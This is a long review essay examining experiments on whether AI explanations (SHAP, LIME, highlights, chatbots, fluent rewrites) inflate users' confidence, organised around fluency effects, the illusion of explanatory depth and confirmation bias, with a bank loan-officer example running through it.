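In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), Okoso, Yang and Baba used a language model to rewrite explanations in different tones. In one task, 215 people saw profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to reoffend within two years. They did this first alone, then with an AI's risk score and reasons in a neutral tone, and finally with the same score and reasons in an assigned tone (formal, authoritative, casual, humorous or neutral again). In another task, 338 people rated their agreement with proposals such as compulsory school uniforms, before and after reading AI-written arguments in favour.

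Tone had a barely significant overall effect on people's confidence in both tasks (p = 0.042 and 0.046), and no two tones differed significantly in follow-up comparisons. Tone did not detectably change the predictions about defendants or how much people thought they knew about the proposals. Since the researchers tested many outcomes, two results this close to the threshold are weak evidence that tone affects confidence.

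Even if the effect is real, it might not come from ease of reading. Participants did not rate how easy the explanations were to read, and their comments varied. One found the casual tone easier to understand because it was like talking to a colleague, while another found it distracting. Changing the tone could also change the claim. In the neutral argument for cancelling student loans, cancellation "can reduce" financial stress, while in the authoritative version it "will decisively reduce" it. Steyvers and colleagues found that expressed certainty alone strongly affects confidence, so an effect of tone could come from the certainty expressed.

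### Experiments that measured how easy people found the text

The largest experiment to measure both ease and confidence tested simplified versions of difficult web texts. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They designed the system to keep as much of the original information as possible, and while refining it they used other Gemini models to check the rewrites for lost or added claims. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original passages, the simplified ones or both, and to answer multiple-choice questions about them.

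People who read the simplified texts rated the task 0.33 points easier than readers of the originals did, and their confidence in their answers was 0.24 points higher, both on five-point scales. But they were also more accurate (48.2% versus 44.3%), so they had some reason to be more confident, and a rating scale can't show whether their confidence rose more than it should have. Participants also rated how easy it was to answer the questions, which is not quite the same as how easy the text was to read.

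The results for individual subjects hint that confidence was somewhat inflated. Guidroz and colleagues highlight accuracy gains in medicine, finance, law, and aerospace and computer science, with the largest, 14.6 points, in medicine. Confidence also rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, which are not among the subjects they highlight for accuracy gains. They did not test whether confidence rose more than accuracy in these subjects.

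*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment with actual explanations of a model's output. The researchers added text written by a language model to visual explanations, then asked participants how well they understood the AI's decisions and how much they trusted it. Both ratings rose. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one effect passes through another variable, the researchers attributed part of the rise in trust to participants feeling that they understood more. But the added text gave participants new content and may also have made the visuals easier to take in, and feeling that you understand something is different from finding it easy to read.

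In a mediation analysis, two effects of the same cause can also look as if one caused the other. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that when an AI expressed high confidence, users relied on it more and reported less mental effort. The AI's stated confidence affected both, so a researcher who looked only at effort and reliance might mistakenly conclude that people relied on the AI because the task felt easy.

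### Does hard-to-read type make people think?

If easy text makes people careless, harder text might make them more careful. If so, the bank could reduce overconfidence by printing its explanations in a font that is hard to read. The best-known evidence came from an experiment in which 40 people solved problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants did better when the problems were in a hard-to-read font.

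Later research did not support this result. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 people, and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on scores. The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016) gives the average scores as 1.43 out of 3 with easy fonts and 1.42 with hard ones. People took slightly longer over the hard fonts, but Meyer and colleagues found little evidence that they reasoned more carefully. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit for non-mathematical problems either, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

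These failures are consistent with Reber and Schwarz's result, because a person may be more inclined to believe a clearly printed statement without thinking any less carefully about it. But they undermine one version of the fluency account, in which ease inflates confidence by discouraging careful thought. The bank should therefore not expect an awkward font to help.

Making an explanation harder to read could increase overreliance, because the explanation also becomes harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, predicted that people would accept fewer wrong outputs when the explanation was easy to take in. They compared highlights, which they considered easy, with written explanations, which they considered hard. Overreliance was lower with highlights on both medium and hard tasks. An easier explanation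 therefore doesn't always lead to more overreliance than a harder one, but the two formats differ in more than ease, so the result doesn't show that ease caused the improvement.

### When ease is a reliable sign

Relying on ease can be reasonable. Suppose the bank's analysts write the reasons for the model's outputs by hand, clearly when the case makes sense and awkwardly when it doesn't. The model is right on 45 of the 50 outputs with clear reasons and 35 of the 50 with awkward reasons. An officer who is 90% sure of the outputs with clear reasons and 70% sure of the others is perfectly calibrated, even if she goes entirely by how easy the reasons are to read.

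Now suppose a language model rewrites all the reasons in clear prose. The outputs haven't changed, so 80 of the 100 are still right, but the officer is now 90% sure of every one. Her average confidence is 10 points too high, and she can no longer tell which outputs to doubt. Her habit was sound until the rewriting removed the link between clarity and correctness.

*Reversing the Truth Effect* describes three experiments based on the idea that people trust statements that are easy to process because, in their experience, such statements tend to be true. After training in which the easy statements tended to be false, participants became less inclined to believe them. The officer could therefore adjust too, but only if she learned which outputs had been wrong.

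Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that language models have broken the link between polished prose and competence on a large scale. Polished prose used to be some indication of competence because it required education and editing, but now it takes almost no effort to produce. They call the result the "Fluency Trap" and report that a study with 81 participants confirms it. Without any help from the interface, participants rated fluent fabrications 6.28 on average and true texts 5.78, a difference that was not significant.

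The argument is plausible, but this result does not establish that fluency was the cause. The comparison was between false and true texts, not easy and hard ones, and people who didn't know the facts would have rated the two similarly even if fluency had no effect. A direct test would present the same fabrications in both fluent and clumsy prose and check whether people believed the clumsy versions less.

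## Testing whether users overestimate their understanding of the model

People can overestimate their understanding of a model even when its explanations are no easier to read than other text. The loan officer who has read a dozen feature lists might find that she can't write down how the model gets from an applicant's features to a default risk. Psychologists detect the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to try to write this kind of explanation.

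### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil introduced the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for testing it. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand several devices, such as a zipper and a speedometer. They then explain in as much detail as possible how one of the devices works, and rate their understanding of it again. The second rating is usually lower. Because participants haven't forgotten anything in a few minutes, researchers usually interpret the drop to mean that the first rating was too high and that trying to explain the device exposed gaps in their knowledge.

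In its original form, the illusion is narrower than general overconfidence. It appears when people judge how well they understand devices or natural phenomena, but doesn't seem to appear when they judge their knowledge of capital cities. People also don't lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining how to make chocolate chip cookies. Chromik and colleagues distinguish the illusion, which affects almost everyone, from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate their performance.

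Chromik and colleagues summarise Rozenblit and Keil's reasons for the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed. If they can name the parts of a system, they often assume they know how the parts work together. They also find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't check whether they know it as easily as they can check whether they know a fact, such as the capital of France. Most people rarely have to explain how complicated things work, so they seldom discover that they can't. Later researchers have proposed other causes. For example, Meyers and colleagues mention the idea that people mistake access to knowledge, such as through a phone, for knowledge of their own.

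### How a feature list could create the illusion

Suppose the loan officer has read feature lists for some applicants with a bad credit history and others who were self-employed. Bad credit history added about 15 points to the average risk of 32%, and self-employment added about 5. She has never seen an applicant with both, but she expects the model to give such a person a risk of 32 + 15 + 5 = 52%. The model returns 75%, because it has learned that self-employed people with a bad credit history default unusually often. Every list she read was correct, and she could pass a test on which features the model uses, but she wrongly assumed that each feature adds the same amount for every applicant.

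Memory could make this worse. Chromik and colleagues suggest that users reduce the individual predictions they have seen to a few rules, and later take those rules to describe the whole model. The researchers observed something like this when six participants thought aloud while exploring a model. One participant remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which made no sense to the participant, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the predictions.

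### Loan requests explained with SHAP

Chromik and colleagues ran their experiment with 40 people supervised by a moderator over video call and 107 who took part online on their own. Most participants in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. All participants played private lenders on a fictional website where people request loans. The model, a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Five features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so there were 384 possible inputs.

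A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's input features. Cells were red if their value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could hover over a cell to see the size of the effect, load 16 other requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

The researchers told participants that a 1 on the seven-point scale meant they could name the features and what the model predicts. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood how much each value mattered and how features might interact.

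The online participants first spent about five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. They then explored the SHAP version for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions, took a test and saw their results. The supervised participants did the same but skipped the predictions without explanations. These are the average ratings at each stage:

| Stage | Online | Supervised |
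|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. In six of them, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The online participants got 2.66 right and the supervised participants 2.85, so both groups had learned a little. The online group's answers were further from the model's predictions than the supervised group's, but the online group was more confident on average.

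In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 72% of online participants and 63% of supervised ones rated their understanding lower after seeing their test results than after exploring the explanations. The researchers conclude that non-technical users of SHAP are prone to the illusion of explanatory depth.

### What the falling ratings can show

If users have this illusion, their ratings of their own understanding should fall when they try to explain the model. In the supervised group, the average rating fell by 0.65 points, and 19 of the 40 participants lowered theirs. Online, the average fell by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Chromik and colleagues suggest that the online participants didn't think hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding. Consistent with this, they spent less time than the supervised group exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes against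 9.8) and writing (6.7 minutes against 10.9). But the researchers recruited the two groups differently and did not assign people to them at random. The supervised participants may also have been more modest because someone was watching.

The online ratings fell sharply only after participants learned their test scores. Someone who learns that she got three of eight questions right would lower her rating regardless of why it was too high. The drop suggests that participants expected to do better, but it doesn't show why.

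The test may also have required more knowledge than participants claimed to have. Their average rating of 4.75 was close to the level defined as understanding which features matter more than others. To put a prediction in the right range, they needed to know how much each value adds and how the features interact, which is closer to the definition of a 7. A participant could therefore accurately rate herself 4 and still fail most of the questions.

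Even if participants did overestimate their understanding, SHAP probably didn't cause most of the error. They rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions. If their final rating of 3.64 was about right, their rating was already 0.69 points too high before they saw any explanation, and the explanations added another 0.42.

SHAP may not have caused even those 0.42 points. Every online participant saw the plain predictions first and the explanations afterwards, so the increase could have come from spending longer with the model. Chromik and colleagues also didn't test anyone who had seen only the predictions. If such a group had scored at chance, the explanations would have improved people's real understanding, and some of the extra confidence would have been justified.

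### Zippers and snow

Meyers and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the procedure itself. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, and ratings of the other five fell from 3.99 to 3.45. Explaining a sewing machine is unlikely to expose gaps in someone's knowledge of helicopters, so the drop for the other five devices probably has another cause.

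The second experiment, with 327 people, added a group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. These participants also lowered their ratings, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half as much as those who had explained a device. Just answering the same question twice seems to cause part of the drop.

The third experiment covered devices, natural phenomena and economic questions. Trying to explain how a zipper works lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the formation of snow. Participants who explained a speedometer rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but rated their understanding of everything else lower.

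Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may have a separate illusion about each topic, and that failing to explain one thing may make them humbler about the rest. Alternatively, the illusion may just be general overconfidence. They also describe an unpublished 2015 study by Roeder and Nelson, in which explaining how to boil an egg lowered participants' ratings of their understanding of other topics by a similar amount. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so people may become more modest even without failing at an explanation.

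This makes Chromik and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Online participants' ratings fell by 0.14 points after they explained the model, about as much as the ratings of people who only copied out text in the two zipper experiments (0.19 and 0.15 points). Supervised participants' ratings fell much more, by 0.65 points, so repeating the question is unlikely to account for the whole drop. But their ratings might have fallen as much after they tried to explain a zipper, and Chromik and colleagues tested neither this nor copying out text.

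The bank could run a better test by showing some officers only the model's predictions and others the predictions with feature lists, for the same length of time. Each officer would estimate how many of ten new predictions she could guess correctly, and then try to guess them. If the lists make people overestimate their understanding, the officers who saw them will give higher estimates than the others, but their scores won't be higher by as much.

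To distinguish the illusion of explanatory depth from general overconfidence, the bank could then ask some officers to explain how the model works and others to explain how a zipper works. If the illusion is specific to the model, the officers who explain the model should lower their ratings of how well they understand it more than the officers who explain the zipper do. They should not become much less sure of simple facts, such as which features the model uses.

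### Answers that an explanation does not contain

Researchers can also look for false understanding by asking a question that an explanation doesn't answer and checking whether people notice. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) did this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a patient had a high risk of a chronic disease. Half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and the other half saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so the researchers could rule out unfaithful explanations as the cause of people's mistakes.

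Each participant saw four explanations. One was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. Another was a graph of how one patient's prediction would change if two of her features changed. A third, called a counterfactual, described the smallest change that would have altered a prediction. The fourth showed the model itself as a formula or tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to tell whether only one of them was true. For example, the bar chart might show that glucose matters most, but it doesn't show whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise her predicted risk, so the right answer to a statement about that effect is "cannot infer".

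Participants judged the settled statements correctly 85% of the time for the graph and 68% for the bar chart, but only 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse on the unsettled statements, which required them to notice what an explanation left out. Their best result on these was 39%, for the counterfactual, and they did significantly worse with the other three explanations.

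Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 for settled statements and 67 for unsettled ones. If we read these ratings as percentages, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 8 points on the settled statements and by more than 27 points on the unsettled ones. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But for the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to unsettled statements were significantly more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell.

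The answer options may explain part of this reversal. "Cannot infer" was always the right answer for these statements, and someone who chose it because she was unsure would naturally report low confidence. Some people may also have answered from general knowledge. They may have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes and answered "true" without thinking that the bar chart showed this.

The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that explanations which are easier to understand are also more likely to mislead. Participants found the bar chart and the graph easier to understand than the counterfactual, and missed more of what these explanations left out. But they found the model itself hard to understand, and were not significantly better at noticing what it left out than what the bar chart or the graph left out.

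In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined how people arrive at these unsupported answers. They interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied.

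The interviewees usually read correctly what an explanation showed. When the researchers asked about something it didn't show, the interviewees rarely said so and instead answered from their own assumptions. Four took the SHAP contributions as a guide to how changing a feature would change the score, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the features mentioned in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine inferred importance from the curves, for example by picking the steepest. Seeing all the explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes.

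The researchers then tested 316 people online. Those who saw only an explanation recognised 28.7% of the questions that SHAP didn't answer and 16.4% of those that the curves didn't answer. Participants who first practised with a chatbot that told them when an explanation couldn't support the answer they wanted scored 49.7% and 34.3%. Those who practised with a fuller version, which also showed them a different explanation that did answer their question, scored 65.7% and 60.6%. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. People who had used the fuller version also did better on questions that the explanation did answer, so they hadn't just learned to reply "cannot tell" every time.

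This experiment shows that people misread explanations, but it did not measure how confident they were in their answers. Participants did rate how easy the explanation was to understand, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though people who used the fuller chatbot noticed more than twice as many gaps as people who used no chatbot. How easy an explanation seems to a user may therefore be a poor guide to whether she knows its limits.

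Neither study tested whether the illusion of explanatory depth causes these misreadings, because neither compared people's ratings of their understanding before and after they tried to explain the model. In the 2026 study, Xuan and colleagues instead propose that explanations leave out most of the details of how a method produced them, and that readers who need those details fill them in with assumptions. Readers can do this without believing that they understand the model in depth, and may just be trying to answer the question helpfully.

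*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) treats the illusion as established, calling it the key bias that leads users to infer information an explanation doesn't provide. The paper proposes a way of pairing explanations and contains no user study. It cites Chromik and colleagues' experiment in support, but that experiment did not test whether the illusion makes people misread explanations.

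### Chatbots and conversational explanations

A chatbot could strengthen the illusion if people mistake its knowledge for their own. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, describes an experiment with 102 university students. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group received no material. The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the chatbot group.

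Unlike the loan experiment, this design rules out differences in wording or content as an explanation, because students with and without the chatbot read the same texts. If the effect is real, it must come from using the chatbot, perhaps because students felt they had helped find the answer.

But the larger gap doesn't establish that the chatbot made students more confident, because those who used it also wrote less accurate explanations than those who read the texts directly. Suppose both groups predict a rating of 5 out of 7. The readers write good explanations and rate them 4, while the chatbot users write worse ones and rate them 3. The gap is 2 points for the chatbot users and 1 point for the readers, even though both groups started equally confident. The chatbot users would still be more overconfident than the readers, but only because they had learned less.

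The students also received explanations of the subjects they had asked about, not of an AI model's output, so we can't assume that a chatbot has the same effect when it explains how a model reached a prediction.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first without help and then with the chance to change their answer after seeing AI advice. Some participants could look up explanations of the model's predictions on a dashboard, while others got them through a conversation. For example, they could ask which features mattered most, or what smallest change would reverse the prediction. In one version, large language model agents ran the conversation.

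Participants understood the system somewhat better with the conversation than with the dashboard, and trusted it more. But they relied too much on the AI with both interfaces, and the language-model agents made this worse. He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may cause this over-reliance.

They infer this from the pattern of results. They set out to test whether a conversation changes users' understanding, trust and reliance compared with a dashboard, not whether users overestimate their understanding. They found that most of their measures of understanding and trust were strongly correlated with reliance, but we can't determine cause from a correlation. Someone who trusts the system for another reason may both follow its advice and take more interest in how it works.

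The language-model agents could also have increased reliance without creating an illusion of understanding. He and colleagues suggest that the agents made explanations seem more plausible, and users can find an explanation plausible without believing they know how the model works. Steyvers and colleagues had already found that people were more confident in a language model's longer answers, even though these were no more accurate than shorter ones.

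To test whether the illusion of understanding causes overreliance, a researcher could ask some users to explain the model before each loan decision and others to explain something unrelated. If the first group lowered their ratings of their own understanding more than the second, and accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones, this would strengthen the case that the illusion causes overreliance.

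## Testing whether users read feature importances as confirming their beliefs

Users who know little about a model often know a good deal about the task, so they can compare an explanation with what they already believe. According to the confirmation-bias account, when the explanation agrees with their beliefs, users become more confident in the model's output, or in their own opinion, than the agreement warrants.

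### Search, interpretation and weighting

Researchers use "confirmation bias" for several habits, and each takes different evidence to show. One is selective search. For example, a loan officer might scan a list of features for something that supports her view and stop when she finds it. To detect this, a researcher could ask for her opinion first, then hide the feature importances and record which ones she chooses to reveal. Eye tracking on a highlighted image would be harder to interpret, because highlights attract attention regardless of what the viewer believes.

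People also tend to read ambiguous information as support for what they already believe. Suppose a chart shows that employment type is the model's most important feature overall, but not which way it pushes the predictions. A loan officer who thinks self-employed people are risky borrowers might take this as proof, and so might a colleague who thinks they are unusually reliable. A researcher could detect this bias by showing the same chart to people with opposite beliefs and asking what it means.

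The officer may also read every number correctly but give more weight to those that agree with her. To test for this, a researcher has to measure the officer's beliefs before and after the explanation, and compare how much they change in response to supporting and contradicting numbers. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Nickerson that also includes biased memory, so a delay before the second measurement could change the result.

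### When a sensible explanation should raise confidence

Giving weight to agreement is not always a mistake. Suppose that the bank's model is right on 80 of 100 files, and that an experienced officer marks each explanation as sensible or odd before she learns the outcome. She finds the explanation sensible in 70% of the cases where the output is right, but in only 35% of those where it is wrong:

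| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks sensible | 56 | 7 | 56 of 63, or 89% |
| Explanation looks odd | 24 | 13 | 24 of 37, or 65% |
| All files | 80 | 20 | 80% |

She should therefore be 89% sure that an output with a sensible explanation is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds that an output is right start at 4 to 1. A right output is twice as likely as a wrong one to have a sensible explanation, so the odds double to 8 to 1, or 89%.

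Now suppose that she finds 70% of the explanations sensible, both when the output is right and when it is wrong. Of the 70 outputs with sensible explanations, 56 are right, and of the 30 with odd explanations, 24 are right. Both rates are still 80%, so it is an error for her to become more confident after a sensible explanation or less confident after an odd one.

The calibration gap would barely reflect these errors. If the officer is 89% confident in the 70 outputs with sensible explanations and 65% confident in the other 30, her average confidence is about 82%, only 2 points above the model's accuracy.

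The bank can't assume that explanations look sensible more often when the model's output is right. A model may reach the right answer using features that no officer would think of, and an explanation may look sensible without describing what the model did. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on artificial images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that marked both would have looked right to the people who designed the images, even though the network didn't use the objects in the centre.

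To test whether confirmation bias affects officers' confidence, the bank could show them the same outputs with explanations that either match or contradict beliefs they stated earlier. The outputs would be right equally often in both cases. Officers would also need practice with feedback, so that they could learn that a match doesn't indicate whether the output is right. Those who were still more confident when the explanation matched would clearly be making an error. The most direct experiments so far have instead measured how much explanations change people's beliefs about the task.

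### Investors who overruled correct predictions

In the first of two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people played an investment game online. In each round, a participant read ten of a stranger's personal traits, then chose whether to keep 10 units of money or lend them to the stranger. A participant who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

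Participants made ten decisions alone, then twenty with predictions from an AI model, and then repeated the first ten without help. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw coloured bars, produced by LIME, that showed how much each trait had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers inferred participants' beliefs by estimating how strongly each trait affected whether they invested.

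From the start, participants tended to avoid competitive borrowers and favour patient ones, which matched the feature-importance bars they later saw. After the bars were removed, they gave competitiveness about two and a half times as much weight as before seeing them, and patience 59% more. They had initially relied most on agreeableness, which had little effect on the model's predictions. They gave it less weight while they could see the bars, but returned to their original weighting once the bars were gone. People who saw only predictions did not significantly change how they weighted any trait in the final round.

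Confirmation bias could explain why the lasting changes were uneven, but so could the lengths of the bars. The bars for competitiveness and patience were long, while the bar for agreeableness was close to zero, and people may remember a long bar better than a very short one. An earlier working paper, also titled *Expl(AI)ned*, presented confirmation bias as an interpretation of the asymmetry, and Bauer and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to test that interpretation.

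Participants were also wrong about competitiveness, since the most competitive borrowers repaid about as often as the others (77% against 80%). When the model predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, participants who saw the bars overruled it 46.5% of the time and decided correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% and 78.9% for those who didn't. The explanation supported participants' suspicion of these borrowers even though the prediction contradicted it, so they rejected many correct predictions.

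A lower opinion of the model overall does not explain why they rejected these outputs. On average, participants who saw the bars expected 71.8% of the model's predictions to be right, and those who did not see them expected 70.6%, a difference that was not significant. The true figure was about 69%. Confirmation bias may have distorted decisions about particular borrowers, but the explanations did not detectably inflate participants' overall confidence in the model.

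### Property experts and euro values

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people from the German property industry to estimate asking prices per square metre for real flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Participants first used sliders to show how many euros they thought each attribute added to or subtracted from the price, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

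They then priced eight other flats. One group had no help, another saw a model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions and a SHAP value in euros for each attribute. Afterwards, everyone set the sliders again without help. Beliefs changed by an average of €299 in the group that saw SHAP values and by about €166 in each of the other two groups. Because beliefs changed even in the group that had no help, some of the change came from answering the same question twice.

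The researchers counted a SHAP value as confirming a belief if both had the same sign. For example, a value confirmed the belief that a balcony raises the price if the balcony also raised the model's prediction. After controlling for people's initial beliefs, each additional €100 in a SHAP value was associated with a final belief about €47 higher if the value confirmed the initial belief, but only €30 higher if it contradicted that belief.

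For beliefs that participants had rated 4 or 5 for confidence, the figures were about €45 and €15. For less confident beliefs, they were €45 and €34, and the difference was not significant. This fits the idea that people protect beliefs they hold firmly, but a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance could account for the difference between the confident and less confident beliefs.

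A SHAP value could count as confirming a user's belief if it had the same sign, even if the amounts were far apart. For example, a user might have thought a balcony added €100 and then seen a SHAP value of €600. Bauer and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter definition, which required the value to be close to the initial belief, and report that their main findings held.

The experiment is good evidence that belief change was lopsided, but weaker evidence that it was irrational. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give a SHAP value the same weight whether or not it agreed with her. This is true if she already knows how reliable the values are. But an estate agent with fourteen years' experience who sees a SHAP value indicating that a balcony lowers the predicted price may reasonably suspect that the model has learned something odd, and the better her grounds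 for believing otherwise, the more she should suspect it. The researchers do not report whether the confident beliefs were more accurate than the others.

We also can't tell which habit caused the asymmetry. A SHAP value in euros leaves little room for biased interpretation, but the experts could have paid less attention to values that contradicted their beliefs, or read those values carefully and discounted them. The analysis measures what participants believed, but not whether they became overconfident in it.

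The new beliefs also affected estimates for a different market. Bauer and colleagues asked for the price of a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern city that was not in the model's training data. When the flat was in a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values estimated €3,140 on average, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. But the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

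### Predicting a model that behaves strangely

A related problem is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People are more likely to call this argument invalid than the same argument about cats.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue that belief bias can distort tests in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output. If the model is usually right, participants can predict its output well by giving the answer they believe is right and ignoring the explanation. A researcher might then credit the explanation for their accuracy.

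To detect this, González and colleagues compared an accurate model with one they had made deliberately strange. Both were built on the language model BERT and answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The strange model had learned a simple rule, which was to return the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Its answers were usually wrong.

The researchers recruited 123 people online to predict the models' answers. Participants saw the model's real answer after each guess, so they could learn its behaviour. Some saw no explanations, while others saw highlights on the ten words with the highest importance scores. The scores came from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or from integrated gradients, which add up this sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

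| Strange model, ordinary passages | Predicted the model's answer | Gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

Without highlights, people mostly missed the rule and often gave the true answer instead. They relied much less on their own beliefs when they saw highlights. An explanation can therefore correct a reader's expectations, but the highlights also narrowed down the possible answers, so participants could have improved without working out the rule.

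The researchers then changed the passages by adding sentences that tend to mislead models but not people. With plain gradients, participants predicted the accurate model's answer 49% of the time and gave the true answer 60% of the time. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the model's answer was sometimes the true one. González and colleagues take this as a sign that participants fell back on their own beliefs.

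In a second experiment, 48 people compared highlights from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When choosing between the accurate model and the strange one, they were right 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When a moderately accurate model replaced the strange one, they were still right 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the rate expected from guessing.

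Participants also described how they expected the worse model to fail. In the harder comparison, half of the comments from people using integrated gradients called the highlighted words irrelevant, compared with about 15% of comments from people using plain gradients. Some people may have rejected the better model because its highlights did not match what they expected a good model to use. González and colleagues note that integrated gradients might still have described the models more faithfully. They did not measure confidence, and they did not vary how well the highlights matched people's beliefs while keeping the highlighting method the same, so the cause remains uncertain.

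### Diagnoses that an AI confirms or contradicts

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues varied agreement more directly and also measured confidence. They asked 81 people, mostly under 35, to read eight short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses for each, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard an AI recommendation with two or three sentences of reasons, and chose and rated again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and arranged for the AI to agree with each participant on four cases and disagree on the other four.

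Average confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed with participants but fell by only 0.09 points when it disagreed. Participants changed their diagnosis after 45.7% of disagreements. The results were similar whether the AI had a human-like or a machine-like voice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this asymmetry in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, because they expect unbiased people to lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement.

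But an unbiased person could produce the same asymmetry by changing her mind. Suppose she thinks one diagnosis is 60% likely and the other two are 20% likely each. She thinks the AI chooses the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should be about 88% sure of her diagnosis if the AI agrees with her. If it recommends another diagnosis, she should switch to that one and be about 54% sure. Her stated confidence in her final diagnosis is then 28 points higher than her initial confidence after agreement and only 6 points lower after disagreement, although she has weighed the evidence correctly.

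The results for participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed are therefore more informative. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than it rose after agreement. Confirmation bias would produce this difference, but people may have kept their diagnosis mainly when they had good reasons for it or found the AI's advice implausible.

The experiment can't show that anyone became overconfident, because the researchers did not treat any diagnosis as correct. Every recommendation also came with reasons, so the AI's agreement might have raised confidence just as much without the reasons. The researchers varied whether the AI agreed with the participant's diagnosis, not whether its reasons matched the participant's beliefs about which symptoms matter.

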